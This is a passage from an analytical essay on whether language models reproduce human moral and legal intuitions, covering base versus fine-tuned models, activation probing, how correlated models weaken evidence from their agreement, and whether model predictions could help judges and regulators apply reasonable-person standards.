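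The results also show how a bias can depend on the base model even when that model barely shows it. One such bias is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Fine-tuning raised OLMo's score on it from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. A researcher who saw only these figures would probably blame fine-tuning and miss the base model's influence, which is visible in two other biases. On those, most of the models built on OLMo moved in one direction and most of those built on T5 moved in the other, whichever instructions they had learned from. Itzhak and colleagues therefore distinguish a latent bias, which the model acquires in pretraining, from the bias that appears in its answers.

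The side-effect effect could therefore come mainly from ordinary text, even though the gap was 0.24 in a base model and 1.60 after fine-tuning, but this is not proven. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from, so any of these could explain a difference attributed to "pretraining". The biases tested were mostly reasoning errors, not moral judgments. The exchange also involved only instructions with example answers, whereas companies usually train chatbots on human ratings as well. Cheung and colleagues could therefore be right that chatbot training produced the "no" bias, even if exchanging the instructions would have changed little.

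A similar exchange could test the side-effect effect itself. A researcher could fine-tune copies of several base models on instructions that never mention blame, intention or harm, such as requests to summarise a text or solve an equation, and fine-tune other copies on ordinary chatbot data. If the gap grew about as much in both groups, fine-tuning would mostly have taught the models to answer questions, and the effect must have come from the base models. If the gap grew only with the chatbot data, that data would be the more likely source.

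### Moral concepts inside base models

Studies from 2026 show that base models learn from text alone to distinguish different kinds of moral concern. The studies use moral foundations theory, which divides these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used linear probes on base models from the OLMo family. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a concept from a model's activations. It calculates

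p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c))),

where h is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that the sentence is about, say, loyalty, and the weights w and the constant c come from training on labelled examples. The weights can also be treated as a direction among the activations, which allows a comparison between concepts. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

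The directions for the six foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent something like a shared concept of morality, as well as separate concepts of care, loyalty and the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part might reflect emotional content in general. Each probe was also trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from examples, so the probes were fitted to a chatbot's way of writing about morality.

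This structure forms early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes probes on 37 versions of a small OLMo model saved during the first 36,000 steps of training. By step 1,000, a probe could detect a moral difference that depended on a single loaded word. Differences that depended on combining several words became detectable at about step 5,000, and accuracy on them levelled off at around 77%, compared with 97% for single words. The side-effect effect needs this harder kind of understanding, since a reader has to combine what happened with what the chairman knew and wanted.

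A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but a probe can also find much that has no influence on the next word. To show that the model uses the information when it answers, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did both in seven base models and their fine-tuned versions. To find a direction for each moral foundation, such as care, they took the average activations for scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. In every base model, all five directions did better than chance, though sometimes only slightly, at picking out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation. Fine-tuning made some foundations easier to pick out and others harder. For example, care became easier to pick out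 in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five foundations became harder in Qwen2.5 7B.

Next, they added a multiple of one of these directions to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Pushing the activations towards a foundation made the models endorse it more, and pushing them away made the models endorse it less. The change was roughly proportional to α for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is good evidence that the directions can affect the models' answers, though not that the models rely on them in the same way when nobody intervenes.

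The finding supports Arbel's view that ordinary text can teach a model a good deal about morality. It is less relevant to whether a base model has the particular schemas he tested, because a model can represent that a story is about harm without the harm making it more likely to call an act intentional. A researcher could test for that link by adding the direction for care to a base model's activations as it processes the chairman story and checking whether its rating of intention changes.

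### Whether base models simply answer badly

The weak effect in base models might be a failure of measurement. When a base model sees a question followed by "Answer:", it may produce a number that often appears in such places, whatever the story said. Suppose that a fraction a of its answers respond to the story and the rest are arbitrary. If G is the gap in the answers that do respond, then

observed gap = a × G.

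If only 13% of base Gemma's answers responded to the story, its measured gap would be 0.51 even if its true gap were 3.83, the same as its fine-tuned version's. The equivalent figure is 15% for Llama and about 4% for Mistral. All three base models' average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale, as we would expect if many of the answers were arbitrary. But a model that processed the story but favored neither end of the scale would also give ratings near the middle.

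Raimondi and colleagues used a single prompt, so they could not tell how much the base models' answers depended on its form. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even finished models' moral judgments could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

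The experiments by Yu and colleagues offer some support for the objection. Adding a moral direction to the activations of base Mistral hardly affected its questionnaire answers, but had about 20 times as much effect on the fine-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was about three and a half times as large after fine-tuning. Yet both base models contained the moral distinctions, so their questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what they have learned. The same may be true of their ratings of intention.

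But base models are not always hard to measure. In the Qwen family, the base models' answers responded two to four times as strongly as the fine-tuned versions' answers. Base Gemma and base Llama also rated bad side effects slightly higher than good ones, so at least some of their answers must have depended on the story. Poor measurement also cannot easily explain the absence of the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' experiment, because Centaur, which was trained to answer questions from experiments, did not show it either.

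Better measurement would make the comparison fairer. Yu and colleagues avoided garbled replies by calculating an average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, rather than sampling single replies. A researcher could also begin the prompt with a few answered questions on a neutral subject, so that the base model learns the format but nothing about intention.

Control questions would be the most useful addition. The researcher would ask about a plainly deliberate act and a plainly accidental one, and compare the gap between these two ratings with the side-effect gap:

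R = side-effect gap / control gap.

If the same fraction of answers is arbitrary in both cases, that fraction cancels out of R, and R can be compared between the base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose that base Llama, with its side-effect gap of 0.24, had a control gap of 1 point between the deliberate act and the accident, while the fine-tuned version had a side-effect gap of 1.60 and a control gap of 7. R would then be 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.23 after it, which would suggest that fine-tuning had mainly taught Llama to answer the question. If base Llama's control gap were instead 7 points, its R would be 0.03, and fine-tuning would have added most of the effect.

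## Weighing agreement among different models

Arbel ran the consent experiment on models from eight companies. Seven of the eight rated consent higher after the material lie than after the essential lie, as people do. He reports a p-value of .035 for this result and describes the lay patterns he found as "robust across architectures". These models have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. The same surprising answer from eight unrelated models would be much better evidence than a match from one model.

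### Where the p-value comes from

The test compares the result with tossing eight coins. Suppose that no model has any tendency to rate consent higher after one lie than after the other, so each model's average is equally likely to shift either way. There are then 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of shifts. In eight of them, exactly seven models shift the way people do, and in one of them all eight do. Therefore

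P(at least 7 of 8) = (8 + 1) / 256 = 0.035.

This is a one-sided test, because it counts only agreement with people. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.070, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible here, since Arbel was looking for a shift in the human direction, but the result is not strong because it meets the cut-off only under that test.

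Counting directions also ignores the size of each shift. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, its consent rating shifted the wrong way by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = .504). Arbel also averaged the sizes of the shifts, using a method that allows for real differences between models. The average was about 0.4 points, and its confidence interval excluded zero both with and without personas. This average is better evidence than the count of seven out of eight, but it still treats the models as independent.

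Both calculations make chance an unlikely explanation, but neither shows what pushed the models in the same direction.

### What the models share

The 256 combinations are equally likely only if each model's shift is unrelated to the others'. That isn't a safe assumption for models from different companies, because they learn from much of the same text. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* covers systems from six of the companies whose models Arbel used. It describes substantial overlap in their training text as likely, although the companies publish too little for anyone to measure it.

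The same study notes that all eight of its systems descend from the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. In machine learning, "architecture" normally means the design of a network. Arbel's models do differ in size, in training and in whether the company releases them for others to run, but "found in models from several companies" would be more accurate than "robust across architectures".

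Later training is also similar across companies, which generally reward their models for being helpful, polite and careful about harm. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* suggests that this similarity is why the models sound alike when they discuss ethics. Some developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass habits from one company's model to another's.

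In Arbel's data, all eight models rated consent much lower than people did after both lies. The coin-tossing calculation gives this a probability of 1 in 256 (.004), so it is even less likely to arise by chance than the seven matching shifts. Without the human ratings, we might wrongly conclude from the models' agreement that ordinary people see little consent even after the material lie. Something the models share, perhaps their safety training, must have lowered all their ratings, and a shared influence of that kind could also have shifted their ratings in the human direction.

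### Correcting for dependence

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of the same household, whose opinions tend to be alike. Suppose that n measurements each have variance V and that every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(V / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m independent measurements has variance V / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that the n related ones are worth:

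m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Eight models with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.6 independent models (8 / 3.1). With a correlation of 0.6, they provide about as much as 1.5.

The table applies this to the consent experiment. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured r for these models' shifts. The last column is calculated on the assumption that, with probability r, all eight models follow the same coin toss, and that otherwise each follows its own. The correlation between any two models is then r, and the chance that at least seven shift the way people do is r/2 + (1 − r) × 9/256.

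| Correlation between models | Worth how many independent models | Chance of at least 7 of 8 matching people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Other forms of dependence would give somewhat different probabilities. But in this example the p-value stays below .05 only if the correlation is less than about .03, so even slight dependence is enough to make the result statistically nonsignificant.

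Each additional model adds less evidence than the one before. However large n becomes, m cannot exceed 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.3, no number of models would provide more evidence than about 3.3 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

The hidden-fee experiment has this problem too. All eight models put enforcement, consent and fairness in the same order, and Arbel reports p < .001 for their agreement. His test treats the models as independent raters, but eight copies of a single model would always agree perfectly on some order and get the same p-value.

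### Thousands of answers to one story

The consent experiment produced more than 3,000 judgments, and Arbel counts each session as a separate subject. This works for estimating how a particular model responds to a particular story, because more sessions average out the randomness in its answers. But a claim about models or stories in general depends on how many models and stories were tested, and running more sessions doesn't increase either number.

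If the models and stories were random samples, the uncertainty about the average shift would be roughly

SE² = V_story / S + V_model / M + V_answer / N,

where SE is the standard error, S is the number of stories, M the number of independent models and N the number of answers. The V terms are the variances of the shift between stories and between models, and the variance due to randomness in single answers. More sessions reduce only the last term. Dependence between models makes M smaller than eight, and S is 1, because every model judged the same purchase.

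Suppose the models' shift varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Even with a million sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in stories of this type would then be at least as wide as 0.35 ± 0.98, or about −0.6 to 1.3 points. The published interval of 0.19 to 0.50 is much narrower because it describes only these eight models and this story.

We cannot learn from one story how much the shift varies from story to story. In people, it did not vary reliably between Sommers's three subjects, which gives some hope that it would be stable in models too. Human ratings already exist for all three, so we could easily check by giving the models the other two pairs of stories, and this would add more to the evidence than thousands of extra sessions about the toy.

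The sessions with personas are also less independent than they look, because all eight models played the same characters in the same conditions. If more of the trusting characters happened to be in the material-lie group, that could have raised every model's consent ratings for the lie. This is probably not the main explanation, since seven of the eight models also shifted in the same direction as humans when they had no personas.

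### How much models' errors overlap

Most research on dependence between models looks at their mistakes. Two good models will agree on many questions just because both are right, so agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that they have a common origin.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed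 for these connections. Arbel chose leading models, which may be more alike than a random selection would be.

Models from different companies may not be independent of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Agreement on a wrong answer does not prove a common origin, because models can independently choose the same tempting answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. Voting did not correct these mistakes, whatever their cause. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

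Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for m to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Arbel also used. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. If the errors of Arbel's eight models had the same average correlation, those models would be equivalent to about 2.1.

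All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The difficulty of some items explained little of the overlap. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to .06. Kohli also reports values of m between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three datasets, so people's errors overlap too, though apparently less than the models' errors do.

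In other studies, the correlation between models' errors varies with the task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), models checked product labels for online shops, and the average error correlation among 21 combinations of model and prompt was .36. It was .53 within a family of models and .34 between families, so using models from different developers reduced the dependence but left most of it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their error correlation was about .65 once a few extreme items no longer dominated it, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

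These studies measured errors, which matters because agreement alone can overstate how dependent models are on one another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, but it bases this on how often the models gave the same answer. Five perfect models would always agree, so some of the apparent dependence may come from the models correctly recognising the same packages.

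None of these tasks involved moral or legal intuitions, and none measured whether models shift together when one detail of a story changes. The correlation between shifts could be smaller than the correlation between errors, since a shared tendency to give low ratings would affect both versions of a story and cancel out. But the correlation between shifts would have to be very small for the p-value of .035 to be roughly correct.

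### Similarity needs a baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared different models' replies to prompts without a correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They represented each reply as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' replies was 71% to 82%, depending on the pair, and many replies compared time to a river. The researchers suggest shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but could not test this because companies keep the details of training private. They also warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

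These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar human replies would be, since people also compare time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study had no human comparison. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the replies expressed different ideas, so a high score can come just from answering the same question. The original study's pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often, which leaves some of the similarity unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter.

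Agreement on moral questions has the same problem. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, each time from a different limited menu of answers. These menus forced trade-offs and showed whether a model's choices contradicted one another. Seven models passed a consistency test that about two of the 39 would have passed by chance.

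Seror then repeatedly mixed samples of these seven models' choices and sorted the models into types, so that a single set of preferences could explain each type's choices. Pairs of models fell into the same type between 24% and 48% of the time, and 30% on average. Models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral shared a type most often. The two models from Meta were not closely linked to each other or to the rest, so models from the same developer did not necessarily make similar moral choices.

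Seror describes a shared core with real variation around it, and attributes the core to regularities in the training data rather than a moral faculty. Most of the models' preferred answers were near the middle of the scale, so some of the shared core could be caution about taking sides, which chatbot training could plausibly have produced.

For the consent experiment, a researcher could build a baseline from control stories, each with two versions that differ in a detail people do not react to, such as the colour of the toy. If the models were independent, at least seven of eight would shift in the same direction, up or down, on about 7% of these stories. If they did so on 30%, agreement among seven models would be fairly common even without a human pattern to learn. The researcher could also use the control stories to estimate r for shifts.

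### What agreement is good for

Agreement among models still helps rule out a quirk of one developer. If Sommers's pattern had appeared only in Claude, it could have come from Anthropic's instructions or from the people who rated Claude's answers. Arbel's models come from four American companies, three Chinese ones and a French one, and seven of them are unlikely to have separately introduced the same quirk. The cause is more likely to be something the models share, most obviously their training text.

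Arbel's view is that models learn lay schemas from ordinary writing. On that view, the models should agree because they were trained on similar arguments, so their lack of independence does not count against it. But the shared training text also includes legal textbooks, Sommers's article and online summaries of it, so we cannot tell from the models' agreement which of these sources produced the pattern.

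Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. With the earlier illustrative probabilities of 0.8 for a lay schema and 0.6 for doctrine, a match from one model favours the schema by 1.33 to 1. If eight models were independent, seven matches and one failure would favour it by

(0.8 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 3.7 to 1.

If all the models took the pattern from the same source, the other seven would add almost nothing to the original 1.33.

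### Comparisons that would tell more

Comparing models that differ in a known way would help. To test whether the consent pattern comes from legal and psychological writing, a researcher could train two small models with the same design and settings, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection without law books, court decisions, psychology articles and discussions of them. The filter would also have to remove text written by chatbots, which could reintroduce the excluded material. If both models showed the pattern, ordinary writing would be enough to produce it.

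If the pattern disappeared in the filtered model, the cause might be less training text overall or less text about deception. A third model, with the same amount of unrelated text removed from its training data, would test whether the quantity of text mattered. Asking the filtered model how much each lie mattered to Steve would show whether it still understood the story. Small models may fail such questions regardless of their training data, in which case the experiment would need larger, more expensive models.

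Models trained mostly in different languages would also be worth comparing, especially where people's judgments differ. Germans showed a very strong side-effect effect, while Rasouli Manesh's Iranian students showed none. If new surveys using the same stories confirmed this difference, a model trained on Persian text should show a weaker effect than one trained on German text. If both models showed the same strong effect, they probably would not have learned it from local habits of judgment. The three Chinese models in Arbel's study do not provide this test, because they also learned from much English text and he compared them with Americans.

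To test whether the pattern is robust across architectures, a researcher would train networks of different designs on the same text. One could be a transformer and the other a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. If only the transformer learned the consent pattern, and both networks predicted text equally well, the pattern would depend on the network's design as well as its training text.

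## What a reproduced pattern shows about reasoning, and what can be done with it

Researchers have drawn both weak and strong conclusions from models that give the same surprising answers as people. The weakest is that a model predicts what people say about the tested stories. Stronger conclusions are about how the model reaches its answers and whether they are its own judgments.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
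|---|---|
| The model predicts lay answers to these stories | A match with people on the tested stories, by a standard fixed in advance |
| It predicts lay answers to new stories | Matches on unpublished stories, including small edits that change people's answers |
| It has a stable internal pattern that produces the answers | The same answers when only the format changes, and a change inside the network that alters these answers and leaves unrelated ones alone |
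| It reasons as people do | Human-like mistakes and side judgments as well as verdicts, and signs that the same considerations lead to them |
| It holds the judgment as its own | The same judgment without a persona, under pressure, and in what the model does when a task depends on it |

The conclusions get stronger down the table, except that neither of the last two implies the other. A model could apply a judgment consistently in everything it does, yet reach it in a way no human would. It could also closely imitate human reasoning while playing a character whose opinions it drops when the conversation ends.

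Success on familiar stories doesn't guarantee success on new ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did better than non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but that several did worse than people on new scenarios that contained irrelevant details. Arbel took all his stories from published studies, so his results mainly support the first conclusion in the table.

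### What it would mean to internalise a schema

Arbel concludes that models have internalised lay schemas. He describes what they have learned as an internal "geometry" of reasonableness, and takes their success with negligence, consent and contracts as a sign of one general ability. These conclusions are about what happens inside the models, but his only evidence is their answers.

Almeida and colleagues are more cautious. They write that brains and computer chips differ as hardware but could share an abstract logic that leads from a story to a verdict. If so, models should agree with people even in experiments designed to distinguish between explanations of human judgment. GPT-4 failed one such test when it treated a rule-breaker as more of a cause in a story where people treat him as less of one.

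The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system's behaviour alone cannot show how the system produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but the only intelligence would be that of the programmers who wrote the conversations.

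No language model could store that much, but Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. His example shows that what a system says and how it produces its answers are separate questions. Real models can take smaller shortcuts, such as reacting to the word "harm".

Some philosophers reply that a schema may just be a stable, general pattern of response. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and we can know this without knowing its molecular structure. Likewise, someone has the lay schema for consent if they would see less consent after an essential lie than after a material one, across an open-ended range of cases. We accept that a juror has a concept of consent without examining her brain. On this view, a model with the same dispositions has the same schema.

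The dispositional reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a human-like mechanism before using the word "schema". But it needs evidence from a wide range of cases, because a disposition also covers cases nobody has tried. Arbel's consent result comes from one purchase, which is a narrow basis for a general disposition. He also cannot rely on the reply alone, because he defines schemas as latent mental models, so something must underlie the answers. He would have to drop either that definition or the claim that answers alone are enough to show a schema.

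Intervening in a model's network can provide evidence of how it produces its answers. Replacing activations has removed the side-effect effect from some models, but it also undid much of their fine-tuning, so it did not isolate a schema for intention.

### Why a test made for people may not suit a model

Psychologists also have to infer mental processes from answers. In the motion-detector experiment, for example, people's answers reversed, and the psychologists concluded that readers imagine what would have happened if the rule-breaker had obeyed. This inference is reasonable because we also know that people often say "if only", regret near misses, and have similar brains and childhoods. That knowledge leaves only a few plausible explanations, and a well-designed experiment can decide between them.

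For a model, there are more explanations to consider. If E is the observed pattern and H₁, H₂ and so on are the possible explanations, the probability of the first one after the experiment is

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / Σ_i [P(H_i) × P(E | H_i)].

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the extra explanations matter. Suppose psychologists start with two equally likely explanations of people's answers, imagined alternatives and a rival process. The probability of the reversal is 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. If they observe the reversal, the probability that imagined alternatives explain the answers rises from 50% to 90%.

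Now suppose that a model might also have learned a pattern in text that gives the same answers without considering alternatives. If this explanation starts with a probability of 0.8 and would produce the reversal half the time, and the other two start at 0.1 each, then

P(imagined alternatives | E) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.40) = 0.18.

The same answers would make the process 90% likely in people but only 18% likely in the model. Someone who expects models to learn human reasoning from human writing would choose a higher starting probability and get a higher result. Arbel and more cautious researchers disagree partly about that starting probability, which matching answers alone cannot settle.

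#### Human and non-human misunderstandings

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about exams. A short exam can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

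They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation, F_h the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l the set that language models might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same inference holds for models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). If they can misunderstand in other ways, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

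In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that the lines did not rhyme. They also tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, a model failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. It also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half it would have got wrong by guessing.

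These failures may be more human than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. They assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it in a Reddit post. To show that the models' mistakes are not human, researchers would need to give people the same tasks. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026. The failure rates are therefore out of date, but the argument about validity does not depend on the exact rates.

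For a lay schema, the "correct" interpretation is the human pattern, even if that pattern is a moral or legal mistake. The two chairman stories can reveal the pattern in people because few people would judge intention by the word "harm" alone. A model that did so would also pass this test. That is a problem for the dispositional view too, because the model would answer differently from people on other stories.

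#### Two inferences that fail to carry over

If people's scores on two moral questionnaires correlate, for example, psychologists can treat both as measures of the same moral outlook. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires. But unlike people's answers, the models' answers to one questionnaire were almost unrelated to their answers to the other. A researcher who gave them only one questionnaire could have mistaken consistent answers for a general moral outlook.

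An experiment on simulated jurors raises the same problem with an explanation borrowed from psychology. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge a sexual assault case. The models rated a White defendant as more likely to be guilty than a Black one, as human mock jurors had in an earlier study. One proposed explanation was the black sheep effect, in which members of a group judge an offender from their own group especially harshly.

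The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking whether one variable affects another through a third. The indirect effect is

a × b,

where a is the effect of the defendant's race on the answers to a further question, here about the group, and b is how strongly those answers go with guilt ratings among defendants of the same race. Sun and colleagues found that the black sheep effect explained part of the racial difference.

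This explanation makes sense for a White juror because she belongs to the group that the offender embarrasses. A model has no race, though Sun and colleagues suggest that its training data might lead it to "identify" with one group. But it might also have learned that harsh verdicts and talk of disgraced groups appear together in text, and that association could produce both sets of answers without any group loyalty. Even in people, mediation is fairly weak evidence of a cause, because the experimenter does not randomly assign the answers to the further question.

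This shows that researchers have to collect background knowledge about models before they can interpret models' answers as they interpret people's, not that models reason differently from people. For the motion detector, researchers could make the alternative outcome easier or harder to imagine and see whether the model's answers change as people's do. They could then look for activations that represent the alternative and test whether removing them eliminates the reversal.

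### Competence, imitation and good reasoning

A model that imitates good moral answers might fail on an unusual case. Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, which distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence, which also depends on how and why a model arrives at them. According to a news report from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they argue that current tests do not prove competence and propose a way to design tests that would.

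Their reason is partly practical. They write that before anyone uses a model to help allocate organs for transplant, evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that it will perform reliably at scale. Nobody can test every case, so it helps to know whether a model gave the right answers for reasons that also apply to untested cases.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly complain that evaluations put too much weight on matching verdicts and too little on the quality of reasoning. But reading a model's explanations would only partly solve the problem, because they may not describe how it reached its verdicts. Researchers could test this by changing a fact that is decisive according to an explanation and checking whether the verdict changes.

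Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues more optimistically that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites readers to try their own dilemmas on the best ones. That claim may be true, but it would not make the models' reasoning human-like. If seeing more consent after the more important lie is a mistake, a better reasoner would not reproduce it. Good answers to readers' dilemmas also would not show that the models reason as well in cases readers did not think to try.

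Answers that a model gives while playing a persona cannot show whether a judgment is the model's own. A researcher could instead have a model handle refund requests for a shop, without assigning a persona or mentioning consent. Some customers would have received the wrong product, and others would have been cheated of reward points they cared about more than the product. The shop's rules would have to leave the choice open, or the model might just be following them. If the model consistently treated the wrong product as the stronger reason to cancel a sale, even when a manager pushed back, the pattern would be guiding its actions as well as its answers.

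### Which legal questions a prediction can answer

Someone who only needs to know what people think can use a model without knowing how it reasons. A barometer helps forecast rain although nothing inside it resembles a storm. But accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, particularly if nobody knows why the model was right.

Arbel divides legal standards into three groups. Descriptive standards, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, concern what people actually think or understand. Normative standards, such as the Hand formula, concern what people should do. Mixed standards concern both, and Arbel puts negligence, consent and contract interpretation in this group.

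He thinks models are most useful for descriptive standards, because there the legal question is about public opinion. For normative standards, he proposes using them only to make a judge's choices visible. If a judge says that no reasonable person would feel coerced by a police search, but simulated people say they would, the judge should admit to making a value judgment rather than reporting a fact. For mixed standards, the model would supply the factual part and the judge would decide the rest.

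The division is sensible, but Arbel's strongest recommendation is for descriptive standards, and his experiments mostly concern mixed ones. His results on negligence and consent therefore cannot show that a model will correctly predict how shoppers read a label.

#### What judges would need to know

Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a case about a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. In 1999 Judge Kimba Wood dismissed a claim for the jet because she thought no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a real offer. Arbel suggests that a judge in her position could ask models to play the teenagers Pepsi was addressing.

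This use depends on the spread of opinion, which models often reproduce badly. The judge has to decide whether reasonable people could disagree, so a minority of 20% might matter a lot. A model that gives the majority answer every time would hide that minority and make the judge more confident than she should be. To validate the tool, researchers would have to check whether it predicts the size of the minority in real surveys.

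Arbel replies to such worries that the realistic alternative is often a judge's guess. Judges are older and better educated than many of the people whose reactions they must imagine, so even a flawed model might do better. This is a good argument for testing models, but his experiments compare models with laypeople, not with judges' guesses about laypeople. A direct test would have judges and models predict the same survey results and compare their errors.

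#### What regulators would need to know

Regulators have a similar problem. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. Arbel cites an estimate that a survey costs the federal government $65,000. He suggests using models to decide whether a full survey is worth commissioning.

One of his proposed experiments tests the label on a juice with artificial flavours. Some simulated shoppers would see only a front label that says "made from natural fruit", while others would also see the list of ingredients. If those who saw only the front were more likely to think the juice entirely natural, the label might be misleading. An agency could first run this test on labels for which it already has survey results, including some that did not mislead anyone, because otherwise a model that called every label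 misleading would be right every time.

A model would be less helpful if the agency wanted to know whether attitudes had changed recently. Arbel warns that training freezes a model's picture of social norms at a certain date, so an old model could be out of date, like the old survey.

### When the format of a question changes the answer

Judges have already asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of legal texts, which is how a typical speaker would understand them. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He argued that the models can provide useful evidence of how people use words because they learn from such varied writing.

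Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policies covered the losses, giving about 30 answers per dispute. The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine formats, keeping the facts the same. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", listed the answers as options, or asked whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss.

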